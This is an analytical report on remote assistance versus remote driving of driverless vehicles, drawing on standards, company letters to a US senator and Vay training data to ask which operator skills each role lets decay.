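# Remote assistance and remote driving: which operator skills each role lets decay

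## The two roles and the skills behind them

Driverless vehicles sometimes stop because their software cannot work out how to go on. The companies that run them therefore employ remote operators, who see the vehicle's camera images over a wireless link and help it continue. For example, a driverless taxi may find its lane closed by cones at unannounced roadworks, where the only way past crosses a line that its software treats as a barrier. The taxi stops and requests help. In remote assistance, the operator answers a question about the scene or draws a path around the cones on a screen, and the taxi then drives itself. In remote driving, the operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to drive the taxi around the cones over the video link.

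The two operators have practised different skills by the time the taxi is moving again. This matters because skills fade when people do not use them, and an operator may need a skill that the job has not called for in months. Operators in an advice-only role cannot steer, brake or accelerate, so they may have no steering skill to lose on the job, but it is unclear what happens to the other skills they need to help a stuck vehicle. No study appears to have measured skill decay in working remote assistants, so most claims about it rest on evidence from other jobs or on reasoning about the task.

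### The standard definitions

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving on a sustained basis, even if only under certain conditions. Those conditions, such as particular streets, daylight or fair weather, are its operational design domain.

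The ADS performs the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of driving. SAE International divides it into six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Choosing the destination is not part of the task. Watching the road and recognising what is on it are as much a part of it as steering, so a person who leaves the task to an ADS also leaves the watching to it.

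The vehicle needs a fallback if a relevant part fails or it leaves its operational design domain. A human user may carry out the fallback by driving on or stopping the vehicle. An ADS does so by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for trips that cannot or should not continue. At Level 4 on SAE International's scale of zero to five, where the vehicle needs no human driver within its operational design domain, the ADS must be able to do this unaided. The vehicle may stop at the roadside or in the middle of the lane. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out that stopping does not by itself reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An operator who answers a request may thus find a vehicle that has stopped as designed but is still obstructing traffic.

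Remote assistance (clause 3.23) is the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" by a person elsewhere to a vehicle in driverless operation, so that the trip can continue "when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage". The ADS performs the complete dynamic driving task even while the person is helping. Remote driving (clause 3.24) is the "real-time performance of part or all" of the dynamic driving task, or of the fallback, by a remote driver. The listed examples are braking, steering, acceleration and gear changes, and the remote driver has the authority to overrule the ADS. SAE International's industry guidance, *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), describes assistance as help "without direct control of the vehicle".

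It is not always clear what counts as advice. In one of the examples in J3016, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. But recognising objects is part of the dynamic driving task, and the ADS is supposed to perform all of that task during remote assistance. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) concluded in a footnote to *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* that, strictly, an assistant may work out what the object is but may not pass the classification to the ADS. They still grouped such cases with remote assistance, since the definitions left it unclear where they belonged. The ambiguity matters fairly little for the operator's skills, because the operator has to look and judge to identify the bag, whatever the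 software then does with the answer.

### Where the boundary is disputed

A more consequential disagreement is over whether someone who only watches a vehicle is driving it. The British Standards Institution (BSI) at first followed SAE International's definition of remote driving. In April 2023 it replaced this with wording adapted from advice to the British government by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. BSI (2023) includes in remote driving "monitoring the driving environment with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". On this definition, a person who watches a moving vehicle with a finger over the stop button is driving the vehicle, even if they never press the button. BSI (2023) excludes any such intervention from remote assistance, but its definition of assistance is wider than SAE International's in another respect, because the advice may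 go to passengers or other road users as well as to the vehicle.

The British wording has not replaced the older one. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, still presents the SAE text as the "current consensus".

Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, draw the line by what the vehicle does with the operator's input. They describe driving software as a chain of three stages:

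- **Sense:** the software locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will move.
- **Plan:** it chooses an action, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed for each part of the path.
- **Act:** a controller turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

Human input can enter at any of these stages. If an operator tells the taxi that the dark patch ahead is a shadow, the information enters at the sense stage. If the operator draws a path around the cones, the path enters at the plan stage. Both are remote assistance, because the software can still check, change or reject the input and then does the driving itself. Input that goes straight to the controller or the actuators is remote driving.

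An operator who has a steering wheel and pedals may therefore still be doing remote assistance rather than remote driving. Shi and colleagues imagine an operator at such a desk helping a vehicle that has stopped for an object it cannot interpret. The operator turns the wheel to indicate that the vehicle should go around the object, or keeps it straight to indicate that it can carry on over it. The software treats this input as a hint about the object, and the vehicle's own wheels need not move in response.

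The British and German-led proposals (most of Shi's co-authors work at German institutes and companies) can classify the same operator differently in an ordinary case. Suppose the ADS has detected something in the lane and a remote assistant tells it that the area is drivable. The ADS may now disregard a real obstacle, and it may be outside its operational design domain, where nobody can rely on it to avoid a collision. Shi and colleagues therefore require continuous monitoring in this situation, but they still call the operator an assistant because the input entered at the sense stage. If that operator is watching in order to stop the vehicle at once, BSI's definition makes the same person a remote driver. J3016 does little to resolve the difference because, as Brettin and colleagues observe, the 2021 text does not directly address remote assistance or remote driving outside the operational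 design domain.

German law separates the two roles. Under the Road Traffic Act, a "technical supervisor" may approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed or suggest a different one, but the vehicle must verify the manoeuvre and may refuse it. The supervisor need not monitor continuously, so Shi and colleagues classify the post as remote assistance. Remote driving has been legal on German public roads only since December 2025, under a separate ordinance that runs for five years.

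The clauses quoted above come from the 2021 edition of J3016, which Shi, Brettin and their colleagues also used, but the standard has since been revised. The standards reseller Nimonik lists SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated September 2026, as the current revision, at 52 pages against 41 for its predecessor. Work on the international counterpart began in August 2023, according to the project entry for *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* from DIN, the German standards body. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) were still urging an update in January 2026 in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, though they conceded that a clearly better taxonomy would be hard to devise. Anyone drafting a contract or a rule should check the quoted wording against the 2026 edition.

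None of these ways of dividing the roles quite fits a question about skills. SAE International's definition of a remote driver includes someone who stands beside a car and holds down a key-fob button while the car parks itself, ready to let go if something gets in the way, even though that person does no steering. BSI's definition excludes this case because it requires the operator to be beyond line of sight, but it includes an operator who watches without using the controls, and who would get a lot of practice at watching and almost none at steering. Shi and colleagues' criterion matches the use of the controls more closely, but it concerns the vehicle's software rather than the person. A role's name is therefore only a rough guide to what its holder practises, and it is safer to consider the skills one at a time.

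### Motor skill, situation awareness and diagnostic skill

Motor skill means controlling movement by continuous hand-eye correction. The remote driver at the roadworks turns the wheel, sees on the screen how the taxi responds, and keeps correcting until it has passed the cones. An assistant drawing a path with a mouse also uses hand and eye, but can check and redraw the line before anything moves, so this practice presumably does little for steering. The same applies to the assistant in Shi's example who turns a wheel only to give a hint, because there is no moving vehicle to correct against.

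Situation awareness means perceiving what is in a scene, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. At the roadworks, an operator might see a worker with a raised arm, understand that the worker is waving a lorry out of the site, and expect the lorry in the gap a few seconds later. A remote driver builds this picture and maintains it while driving. A remote assistant who opens a request has to build it from nothing, for a street that was not on the screen a minute ago, and can drop it once the taxi is on its way. These are plausibly somewhat different abilities, but the definition covers both.

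Diagnostic skill means working out why a system is stuck or wrong, including when it has misread the scene. Suppose a taxi reports an obstacle where the operator sees an empty lane. The sensor may have picked up a reflection, or there may be a low kerb that the camera shows badly. "Proceed" is good advice only if the cause is a reflection. German rules already require something similar. After a vehicle has brought itself to a minimal risk condition, the technical supervisor must find out what triggered the manoeuvre, and whether it was necessary, before the vehicle leaves that state.

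### Decay, lapses and skills never learned

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. On a recording of an incident, it would look the same as a lapse of attention or a lack of training. Suppose an assistant approves a path and overlooks a lorry. If she used to notice such things reliably but has had no occasion to for half a year, decay is a fair explanation. If she noticed one an hour ago but was tired, or had just switched from another vehicle's request, her attention lapsed. She still has the skill, so a refresher course will not help, but a rest or a better alert might. If nobody ever taught her to read a worker's signals, she has not lost that skill and needs initial training.

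A single poor result from an experienced assistant is compatible with all three explanations. To show decay, a researcher must test the same people at least twice, once when they have the skill and again after a retention interval, the time between the last use of a skill and the next test of it or need for it. Ideally, a comparison group keeps practising in the meantime.

Only assistants who have steered a vehicle over a video link can lose that skill. A former remote driver who moves to an advice-only job probably will, but the loss is harmless as long as the job stays advice-only. It matters once the employer adds last-resort control, which is permission for a remote assistant to move the vehicle directly when advice has failed. SAE International allows people to change roles during a single trip, so an assistant who takes control becomes a remote driver for those few minutes. The assistant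 then needs motor skill only rarely, and in situations that neither the software nor advice could resolve.

The table below sorts the skills by how often each role requires them. It is based on an analysis of the tasks, not on measurements of operators at work. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude skills and training from their framework. "Remote driver" means someone who steers the vehicle, and "constantly" means the whole time they are driving.

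| Skill | Remote assistant, advice-only | Remote assistant with last-resort control | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor skill | Never | Sometimes: only after advice has failed | Constantly |
| Situation awareness | Sometimes: at each request, and while watching a manoeuvre | Sometimes: as for advice-only, and throughout any direct control | Constantly |
| Diagnostic skill | Sometimes: when the cause of the stop is unclear or the vehicle's account looks wrong | Sometimes: as for advice-only, and in judging that advice has failed | Sometimes: when the ADS, the vehicle or the video link misbehaves |

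## How remote assistance works and what it lets operators practise

Much of the public record on remote assistants' daily work comes from one exchange of letters. On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent questions about remote operators to seven companies that run or test driverless vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven had replied by the end of March. The combined file of replies opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from the driverless-truck company Aurora. The companies were describing themselves to a senator who doubted their safety, and none of them discussed skill decay. But they described the task step by step, in enough detail to infer what an assistant gets to practise.

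### One request at Waymo

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, runs the largest service of this kind in the United States. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a taxi that comes to a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The ADS cannot determine with confidence which lane the cones are meant to close, so it sends a question. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the ADS also sends requests from ambiguous scenes that it could confidently get through alone.

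The company's system matches the request with an available assistant who is certified for that type. Waymo sets a separate test for each type, and an assistant's account gives access only to the tools for the tests that person has passed. For the request about the cones, the assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D drawing of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The assistant then indicates which lane is closed.

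Each exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, from the request to the arrival of the answer. The median one-way connection delay is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, so operators presumably spend most of the time looking and deciding.

The ADS compares the answer with its current sensor data and may follow, postpone or reject it. In a video Waymo has published, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, the assistant proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. After each request, the assistant returns to a pool and waits for the next one, which will usually come from another car. If advice does not get the car moving, Waymo may send roadside staff to retrieve it manually.

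Some requests do not concern the road, and the simplest only require an assistant to check whether anyone is in the cabin or whether it is clean. The Event Response Team, a group of senior assistants in the United States, handles much harder work involving collisions, police and towing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described one emergency in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. That assistant had to handle an emergency and understand a street some two thousand miles away. Assistants who only check cabins have the same job title but practise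 neither skill.

### The forms that advice takes

The least demanding advice about the road is a yes or a no. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation that it is safe and appropriate to proceed. The assistant has to assess the junction, but the software has already determined what to do. The question about the cones is a little more open because the assistant must choose between lanes.

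In other requests, the vehicle proposes a plan. Motional, which develops driverless taxis in Las Vegas, described how its vehicle stops at an ambiguous scene and sends the assistant an account of the situation and a proposed course. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another. If cars have blocked a pick-up area, for example, the assistant may suggest changing lanes twice in a row to get round them rather than waiting for the traffic to clear.

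The assistant does most of the planning when suggesting a path from scratch. On one narrow, blocked street, a Waymo assistant guided a car partly into a private driveway, which the software normally avoids, so that a truck could get by. Waymo reserves path proposals for its most complex cases and handles most requests as questions and answers, so its assistants probably choose paths much less often than they interpret scenes.

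A path may also consist of waypoints, which are points on the road that the vehicle should reach in turn. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) describe a prototype they built at the Technical University of Munich. Their 36 participants saw a series of photographs taken along about 50 metres of an American residential street. When the simulated car requested support, they clicked on the road surface to show where it should go next, and a click anywhere else produced an error message. The study tested a screen layout on volunteers and did not measure operators' skills, but it does show that the prototype required little physical work. Participants needed only one click to set a suitable point, and the scene stayed still until they clicked.

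### Five advice-only designs

The letters from Waymo, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Aurora describe much the same division of labour, in which the ADS makes the final decision. The table compares the details that affect what operators can practise.

| Company | What the assistant contributes | What the ADS does with it | What else affects practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (taxis) | Answers, lane choices, suggested paths | Uses, delays or rejects it | Each assistant handles only the request types for which they hold a certificate |
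| Zoox (taxis) | An assessment of the scene or a suggested path | Decides whether and how to follow it | The assistant sees and hears what the ADS does, and sees what it intends to do |
| Motional (taxis) | Approval of a plan, another path, or a direction to move or stop | Checks the surroundings again before moving | The vehicle is usually stationary or very slow |
| May Mobility (shuttles and taxis) | Approval or suggestion of a move outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | Must validate it; may reject, adjust or delay it | A small team works from one site |
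| Aurora (trucks) | Information or advice | Follows it only if and when it finds a safe way | Some assistants used to drive trucks or test vehicles for the company |

None of the five companies lets an assistant steer, brake or accelerate in normal service. Waymo comes closest, with a tool that lets an assistant move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but it has used the tool only in training. Nuro, which supplies driving software to other companies, describes a similar advice-only arrangement. Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets assistants take direct control of a vehicle in service, and it allows this only as a last resort.

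The differences are small but could affect operators' skills. Waymo says that its assistants do not monitor vehicles. Zoox wrote that its team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but also that its assistants are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. If Zoox's assistants watch the vehicles between requests, they practise keeping track of the traffic, which Waymo's assistants do not. It is unclear from the letter how closely they watch.

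Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences, as remote assistants. They are practised at handling heavy vehicles, but that skill may decay because their new job gives them no chance to use it. An assistant who has only driven a family car can keep practising car driving on the way to work.

Some outside evidence supports the companies' descriptions of how these designs work. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and spent several days at one of its centres. Waymo reports that the audit found the work met the definition of remote assistance, not remote driving. The other letters mention no comparable audit.

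A separate claim, that the vehicles would refuse dangerous advice, has weaker support. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff contested it by citing a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Austin after an assistant gave it wrong information. The dispute matters for safety and makes the assistant's judgement more important.

### How much practice each assistant gets

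On 17 February 2026, about 70 Waymo assistants were on duty worldwide at any one time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Roughly half were in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest were in the Philippines. They supported a fleet of just over 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

The fleet has grown since. In October the motoring journalist Stumpf (2026) reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo had about 4,000 cars and was providing more than half a million paid rides a week. Citing the news site Semafor, the article says Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses state data that show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week.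 Waymo does not seem to have published a newer count of assistants.

The February figures do not show how many requests each assistant handles. Seventy posts staffed around the clock come to 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 340 miles of driving for each hour on duty. If the cars sent one request every 10 miles, an assistant would receive around 300 in a nine-hour shift. If they sent one every 1,000 miles, the assistant would receive about three. The published figures are consistent with either rate, and the two would affect skill very differently. The number of rides is no better a guide, because Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, and an empty car can also get stuck.

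Markey asked seven companies how many requests their operators receive and what share of sessions ended with human input that changed the vehicle's plan. The second figure would have been an even better measure of practice than the first. All seven refused to disclose how often their operators intervene, Markey's office reported. Waymo has the figures, broken down by city and time of day, but treats them as trade secrets. May Mobility objected that companies count these events differently and that the numbers could mislead. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Markey has since asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

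Waymo also argued that the number of requests reveals little about how well its software drives, because the software resolves so many of them on its own. That may be right, but an employer or regulator concerned with operators' skills would want to know how many answers of each type each assistant gives, and the longest gap between consecutive answers of the same type. A company that logs every interaction, as Waymo does, could presumably calculate these figures from its records. Without them, nobody can calculate how much practice each assistant gets or the retention interval for any particular skill.

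In February, Waymo had about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty. To keep that ratio with 20,000 cars, it would need about 470 assistants on duty. It expects to need fewer, since requests per mile have been falling. But if it hires on anything like that scale, many of its assistants at the end of 2027 will be new to the job, and their mistakes will often come from skills they have not yet learned rather than skills they have lost.

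### What the work trains

An assistant who answers questions about the road all day practises reading unfamiliar scenes quickly. Waymo measures this skill by scoring its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Motional by recording how long they take to connect to a vehicle and resolve its request. Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition. Assistants probably get better at scene reading over the months, at least for the types of request they see often, though none of this evidence shows that they do.

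Assistants get less regular practice at choosing a path, for the reasons given above. The task also relies more on planning than a driver's choice of path does, because the assistant has to settle on a path in advance, allowing for the vehicle's width and turning circle, and then leave the software to follow it. A driver who misjudges a gap can correct the error by steering partway through.

The third skill is knowledge of local road rules, which an assistant needs to judge whether a car may cross a solid line or go through a dark junction. This knowledge is close to the centre of the job at May Mobility, where the assistant's role is to rule on moves outside the vehicle's usual behaviour. How assistants maintain it depends on where they live. Those in Michigan drive on American roads in their free time. Those in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, and Waymo trains them in the rules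 of the places where its cars operate. Markey's office regards this as an unprecedented risk. A US licence shows that someone once passed a test on American rules, but it is little evidence of how much they remember ten years later. A stronger reason for concern is that assistants abroad use those rules only in their work and training, so they may never use a rule that seldom comes up in requests.

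Remote assistants who only give advice don't practise steering. They also don't practise allowing for the delay between turning the wheel and seeing the result, as remote drivers must. Companies told Markey's office that their average one-way delays ran from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and his staff cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. An assistant can work with such a delay without learning to compensate for it, because the vehicle controls its own movement.

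Certifying assistants by request type probably narrows their practice further. Two Waymo assistants who have worked the same number of hours may have spent them on different kinds of request. Reserving difficult requests for qualified people is sensible, but it gives junior assistants no live experience of them. A member of the Event Response Team who spends the day on collisions and calls to the police may seldom answer an ordinary question about cones, unless the team also takes routine requests, which Waymo's letter does not specify.

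### Why repetition may teach less than it seems

Even an assistant who handles hundreds of requests may learn less from them than the number suggests, because of two features of the job.

Assistants do not follow a vehicle between requests. An assistant can rewind the video to see what led up to a question, but mostly cannot see what happens after answering it. When the car drives on, the assistant returns to the pool and opens a request from somewhere else. If the suggested lane turns out to be closed again round the corner, another assistant may well get the next question, and the first may never hear about it. People tend to improve at a judgement when they find out how it turned out, as a remote driver does within seconds of picking a bad line past the cones.

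This deprives the assistant of practice at prediction, the last of the three parts of situation awareness. Suppose an assistant judges that a parked lorry is about to pull out and advises the taxi to wait. If the taxi then finds its own way past, the assistant may not see whether the lorry moved. Waymo's team leaders hold monthly coaching sessions based on a sample of each assistant's cases, and May Mobility turns sessions that could have gone better into training simulations. These reviews supply some of the missing feedback, but they come late, and a sample leaves out most cases. None of the companies explains in its letter whether or how an assistant learns that the ADS has rejected a suggestion.

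The ADS also resolves most requests before an answer arrives. Waymo says "a vast majority" but gives no figure. At the construction site, for instance, the car may get a better view of the cones and pick the correct lane while the assistant is still looking at the video. The assistant has then practised perceiving the scene, and perhaps begun to understand it, but has not had to make a decision. Many requests may disappear before anyone opens them and so provide no practice. A count of requests would therefore overstate how many decisions assistants make.

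The effect on the difficulty of the remaining cases is less clear. If the software resolves the easy questions itself and leaves the hard ones, as seems likely, assistants would make fewer but more instructive decisions. But the ADS also sends questions when it could confidently proceed, so some easy ones must still reach assistants who answer quickly enough.

For some requests, the car does have to wait for a person to answer. This caused delays during a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, which affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They handled most dark signals without trouble, but cars that had requested confirmation were designed to stay put until an assistant replied. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual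 volume. Answers slowed, some cars stood waiting at dark junctions, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those eleven hours. The count includes ordinary traffic jams as well as stops at dark signals, and Waymo points out that a stop does not prove that the car needed help. Still, the assistants on duty that evening must have answered far more questions about dark junctions in a few hours than they would in a normal week. A monthly or yearly average would not show this. An assistant with a great deal of experience with dark signals might have gained nearly all of it on one evening a year ago.

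### How better software changes what assistants practise

After the power failure, Waymo introduced a way to mark a whole district as blacked out. Its cars now have more context when they meet a dark traffic signal there, and they send assistants fewer requests. Other road users wait behind fewer stationary taxis, but assistants will lose most of the practice they would have had in the next power failure.

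Motional has published figures for the same process over a longer period. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles. The software has since become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects, and in March 2026 the company put the share at about 6%. An assistant who joined in 2022 would have spent most requests getting vehicles past obstructions, which now account for only a small share of requests.

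Motional did not disclose the total number of requests, so these shares could have changed in more than one way. If every other kind of request stayed as common as before, obstacle requests must have fallen by more than 99% and the total by nearly 90%. Each assistant would then have far less to do, unless Motional cut the number of assistants to match. If the total stayed the same, the other kinds must have grown more than ninefold, and the assistants would be as busy as ever but with different work. In its letter, Motional gives unusual traffic controls and congested pick-up areas as examples of current requests but doesn't say how common they are. Its operation may also not be typical, since Markey's staff say it usually has a person in the vehicle to supervise.

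In both cases the assistants lost regular practice at what had been their main task, partly because of how the software learns. Motional uses path plans that a human has reviewed as training data, and says it aims to reduce the need for assistance. The more often assistants solve a type of problem, the more examples engineers have for teaching the ADS to solve it alone, so common requests are likely to disappear first. Assistants would then be left with a changing set of rarer problems that they have had less chance to practise.

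Assistants could stay busy even as requests per mile fall. Waymo wrote that its staffing "will change accordingly", so the number of requests per assistant could stay level. An employer would have to count each type of request separately to notice that a busy, experienced assistant had not guided a car round an unusual obstacle for, say, eight months. The few obstacle requests that still arrive would also tend to be ones the improved software could not handle, so they would probably be harder than those the assistant learned on.

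## How remote driving works, as a daily job and as a last resort

The skills a remote assistant practises depend on the requests that come in. A remote driver steers and brakes on every trip, so those motor skills stay in use for as long as the job consists of driving. Where direct control is an occasional last resort, an assistant may have to steer a vehicle for a minute after perhaps weeks of only answering questions. Following one turn of the wheel from the desk to the vehicle and back shows why this is difficult.

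### The control loop

The Berlin company Vay Technology runs a car-sharing service in Las Vegas in which remote drivers bring electric cars to customers. Hans and Adamy (2025) describe its equipment in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*. Cameras on the car send video over the mobile network to three screens at the driver's desk, which show the view to the left, ahead and to the right. Microphones outside the car send traffic noise to the driver's headphones. The driver compares the picture with the path the car should take, then turns a steering wheel or presses a pedal. These commands travel back over the network to the car, which applies them to its steering, motor and brakes. The driver sees the result on the screens and makes the next correction.

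A driver in the car goes through the same cycle with almost no delay, whereas a remote driver sees the road slightly late and each command takes time to reach the car. Over a link like the one in Waymo's letter, with a median delay of about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres, the round trip would add about 300 milliseconds, not counting the time the car's steering and brakes take to respond.

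The distance a vehicle covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the delay. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car going 10 mph (about 4.5 metres per second) travels 1.3 metres before a correction takes effect. At 2 mph it travels about 27 centimetres, and at 35 mph nearly 4.7 metres.

Suppose a car is moving at 10 mph towards a barrier, and the driver decides to brake when the barrier appears to be three metres away. At a firm deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs about two metres to stop, so a driver in the car stops with a metre to spare. A remote driver brakes equally hard at the same apparent distance, but the car is already 0.7 metres closer than the picture shows and travels another 0.7 metres while the command is on its way. Only about 1.7 metres remain when the brakes start to work, and the car hits the barrier at roughly 4 mph.

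Delay causes a different problem in steering, because steering consists of many small corrections. If the car drifts left, the driver turns the wheel to the right, and for a third of a second nothing seems to happen. The natural response is to turn it further. Both corrections then take effect and the car swings too far right, so the driver has to correct again, still working from an old picture. A practised remote driver presumably learns to make one measured movement and wait for it to show on the screen. This habit suits a particular delay, but the delay on mobile networks varies. Vay's display shows the current delay, and a remote driving system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition if the delay exceeds a set limit.

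### Driving without the feel of the car

Remote drivers sit at a desk in a chair that does not move and watch a flat picture, so they cannot feel the car brake, use both eyes to judge distance or lean forward to see past an obstruction, as they would in an ordinary car. The camera's position can make objects look nearer, farther or larger than they are, and a low object close to the car may not appear on any screen.

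Vay uses other signals to replace some of the physical sensations a remote driver lacks. The steering wheel pushes back against the driver's hands. The driver has to read from an on-screen gauge how sharply the car is braking, accelerating or cornering, which someone in the car would feel without effort. Blue lines on the video mark the car's path, with an extra metre on either side to allow for things like the opening doors of parked cars.

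Braking seems to suffer most in remote driving. When Hans and Adamy surveyed 19 of Vay's remote drivers, 11 described braking as challenging, mainly because they could not feel the deceleration and found speed and distance hard to judge. Some had worked out techniques. One lined up a box on the display with the stop line, and another came off the accelerator a few metres before it seemed necessary. A driver with more than 3,000 km of remote driving said it was "second nature now to know when to start feathering the brakes".

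### How quickly remote drivers improve

The most detailed evidence on how people learn to drive remotely also comes from Vay. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analysed 14,291.65 km driven by 25 trainee remote drivers on public roads in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. All the trainees had held a driving licence for at least two years. A safety driver in the car could take over with the pedals or the wheel. The trainees drove only in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or lower.

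Hans and Adamy counted 183 times that safety drivers took over because of something the remote driver did or failed to do, excluding technical failures and other road users' mistakes. Takeovers per 100 km fell steeply over a driver's first 400 km, or about 19 hours at the trainees' average speeds, and then levelled off. Average speed rose over the same period, from about 11 mph among drivers with less than 200 km of experience to about 14 mph among those with more, so the improvement did not come from extra caution.

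The curve may slightly overstate how much drivers improved. All 25 drivers contributed data from their first 200 km, but only 18 did so from 200 to 500 km, and 16 from 500 to 800 km. If the weaker trainees dropped out early, part of the fall in takeovers reflects who remained. Hans also works in Vay's operational safety department, and Vay sells remote driving. But the takeovers are recorded events, and selection alone seems unlikely to explain such a large fall.

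The other paper by Hans and Adamy uses the same 183 takeovers and the same kilometres, so its learning curve does not independently confirm the first one. Besides the survey, it adds a classification by severity and an analysis of harsh manoeuvres. In the most common severity class, with 104 cases, other road users would have had to react, though not in an emergency, or the car would have committed a minor traffic offence. Only two cases carried a significant chance of damaging the car. These counts don't measure crashes avoided, because a safety driver acts before anyone knows how a situation would have ended.

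Even experienced motorists needed those first few hundred kilometres to learn to drive well over a video link. If a remote assistant who has only ever driven from inside a car takes control and drives poorly, it is therefore more likely because they never learned the skill than because it decayed.

### Which mistakes practice removes

Trainees had to tell the safety driver what they saw and intended, so the takeovers help distinguish errors in perception from errors in control. Among drivers with less than 200 km of experience, 27 takeovers followed late braking for a stop sign or traffic light. In 25 of these, the trainee had seen the sign or light and called it out but did not brake adequately. In the other two, the trainee was watching other road users and did not react to the sign or light. Hans and Adamy suggest that drivers were still adapting to a desk where visual displays partly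 replace physical sensation.

Late braking of this sort at 6 mph or more led to a takeover about once every 165 km among the least experienced drivers and once every 1,270 km among the rest. The least experienced drivers left the lane during a slow turn once every 197 km, compared with once every 5,080 km for the rest, although the second figure rests on only two cases. Both errors involve controlling the car's movement, and both became much less frequent with practice.

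Drivers' judgements about traffic also improved with experience. In 69 cases, which Hans and Adamy label impatience, the remote driver did not respond in time to another road user or an obstacle. Drivers in their first 200 km accounted for 49 of these cases. Those beyond 500 km accounted for five, although they drove slightly farther in total. Several drivers in the survey described looking further ahead and trying to predict what pedestrians and cyclists would do. Remote driving therefore seems to train situation awareness as well as motor skill, and it gives drivers immediate feedback on their predictions, which remote assistants mostly don't get.

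Last-resort control usually takes place at a crawl, and going slowly clearly did not make remote driving easy for these trainees. About 44% of their lane departures and 61% of their late responses to other road users happened below 6 mph. Hans and Adamy conclude that low speeds are particularly error-prone, but their figures don't establish this, because they do not report the time spent at each speed, and cars in city traffic spend a good deal of time moving slowly. The low-speed errors also tended to happen at junctions and in turns, which are difficult in themselves.

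Harsh manoeuvres are a less reliable measure of skill. Hans and Adamy examined 2,644 km of driving by 20 of Vay's remote drivers, some of it with nobody in the car. They counted 558 cases of hard braking, 979 of hard acceleration and 142 of sharp steering. (These add up to 1,679, but the paper gives a total of 1,646.) When drivers braked late and hard for a sign or red light, the car had been going faster than 12 mph in almost nine out of ten cases. In about a quarter of the sharp turns, the driver entered at 12 mph or more and corrected the steering partway through, as one would expect from someone working with delayed video. But the more experienced drivers accelerated hard more often, perhaps because they were more confident, so a harsh manoeuvre is not always a mistake.

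### How regular the practice is

Someone whose whole job is remote driving uses the motor skill every working day. Hans and Adamy do not report how many hours each driver works or how long the breaks between sessions are, so the retention intervals at Vay are unknown, though probably short. In the survey, 15 of the 19 drivers had driven more than 1,000 km remotely, and five had driven more than 2,000 km. At the speed of the more experienced trainees, 2,000 km takes nearly 90 hours, or over two working weeks of continuous driving. Neither paper includes a test after a long break, so they show how remote drivers acquire the skill but not how fast they lose it.

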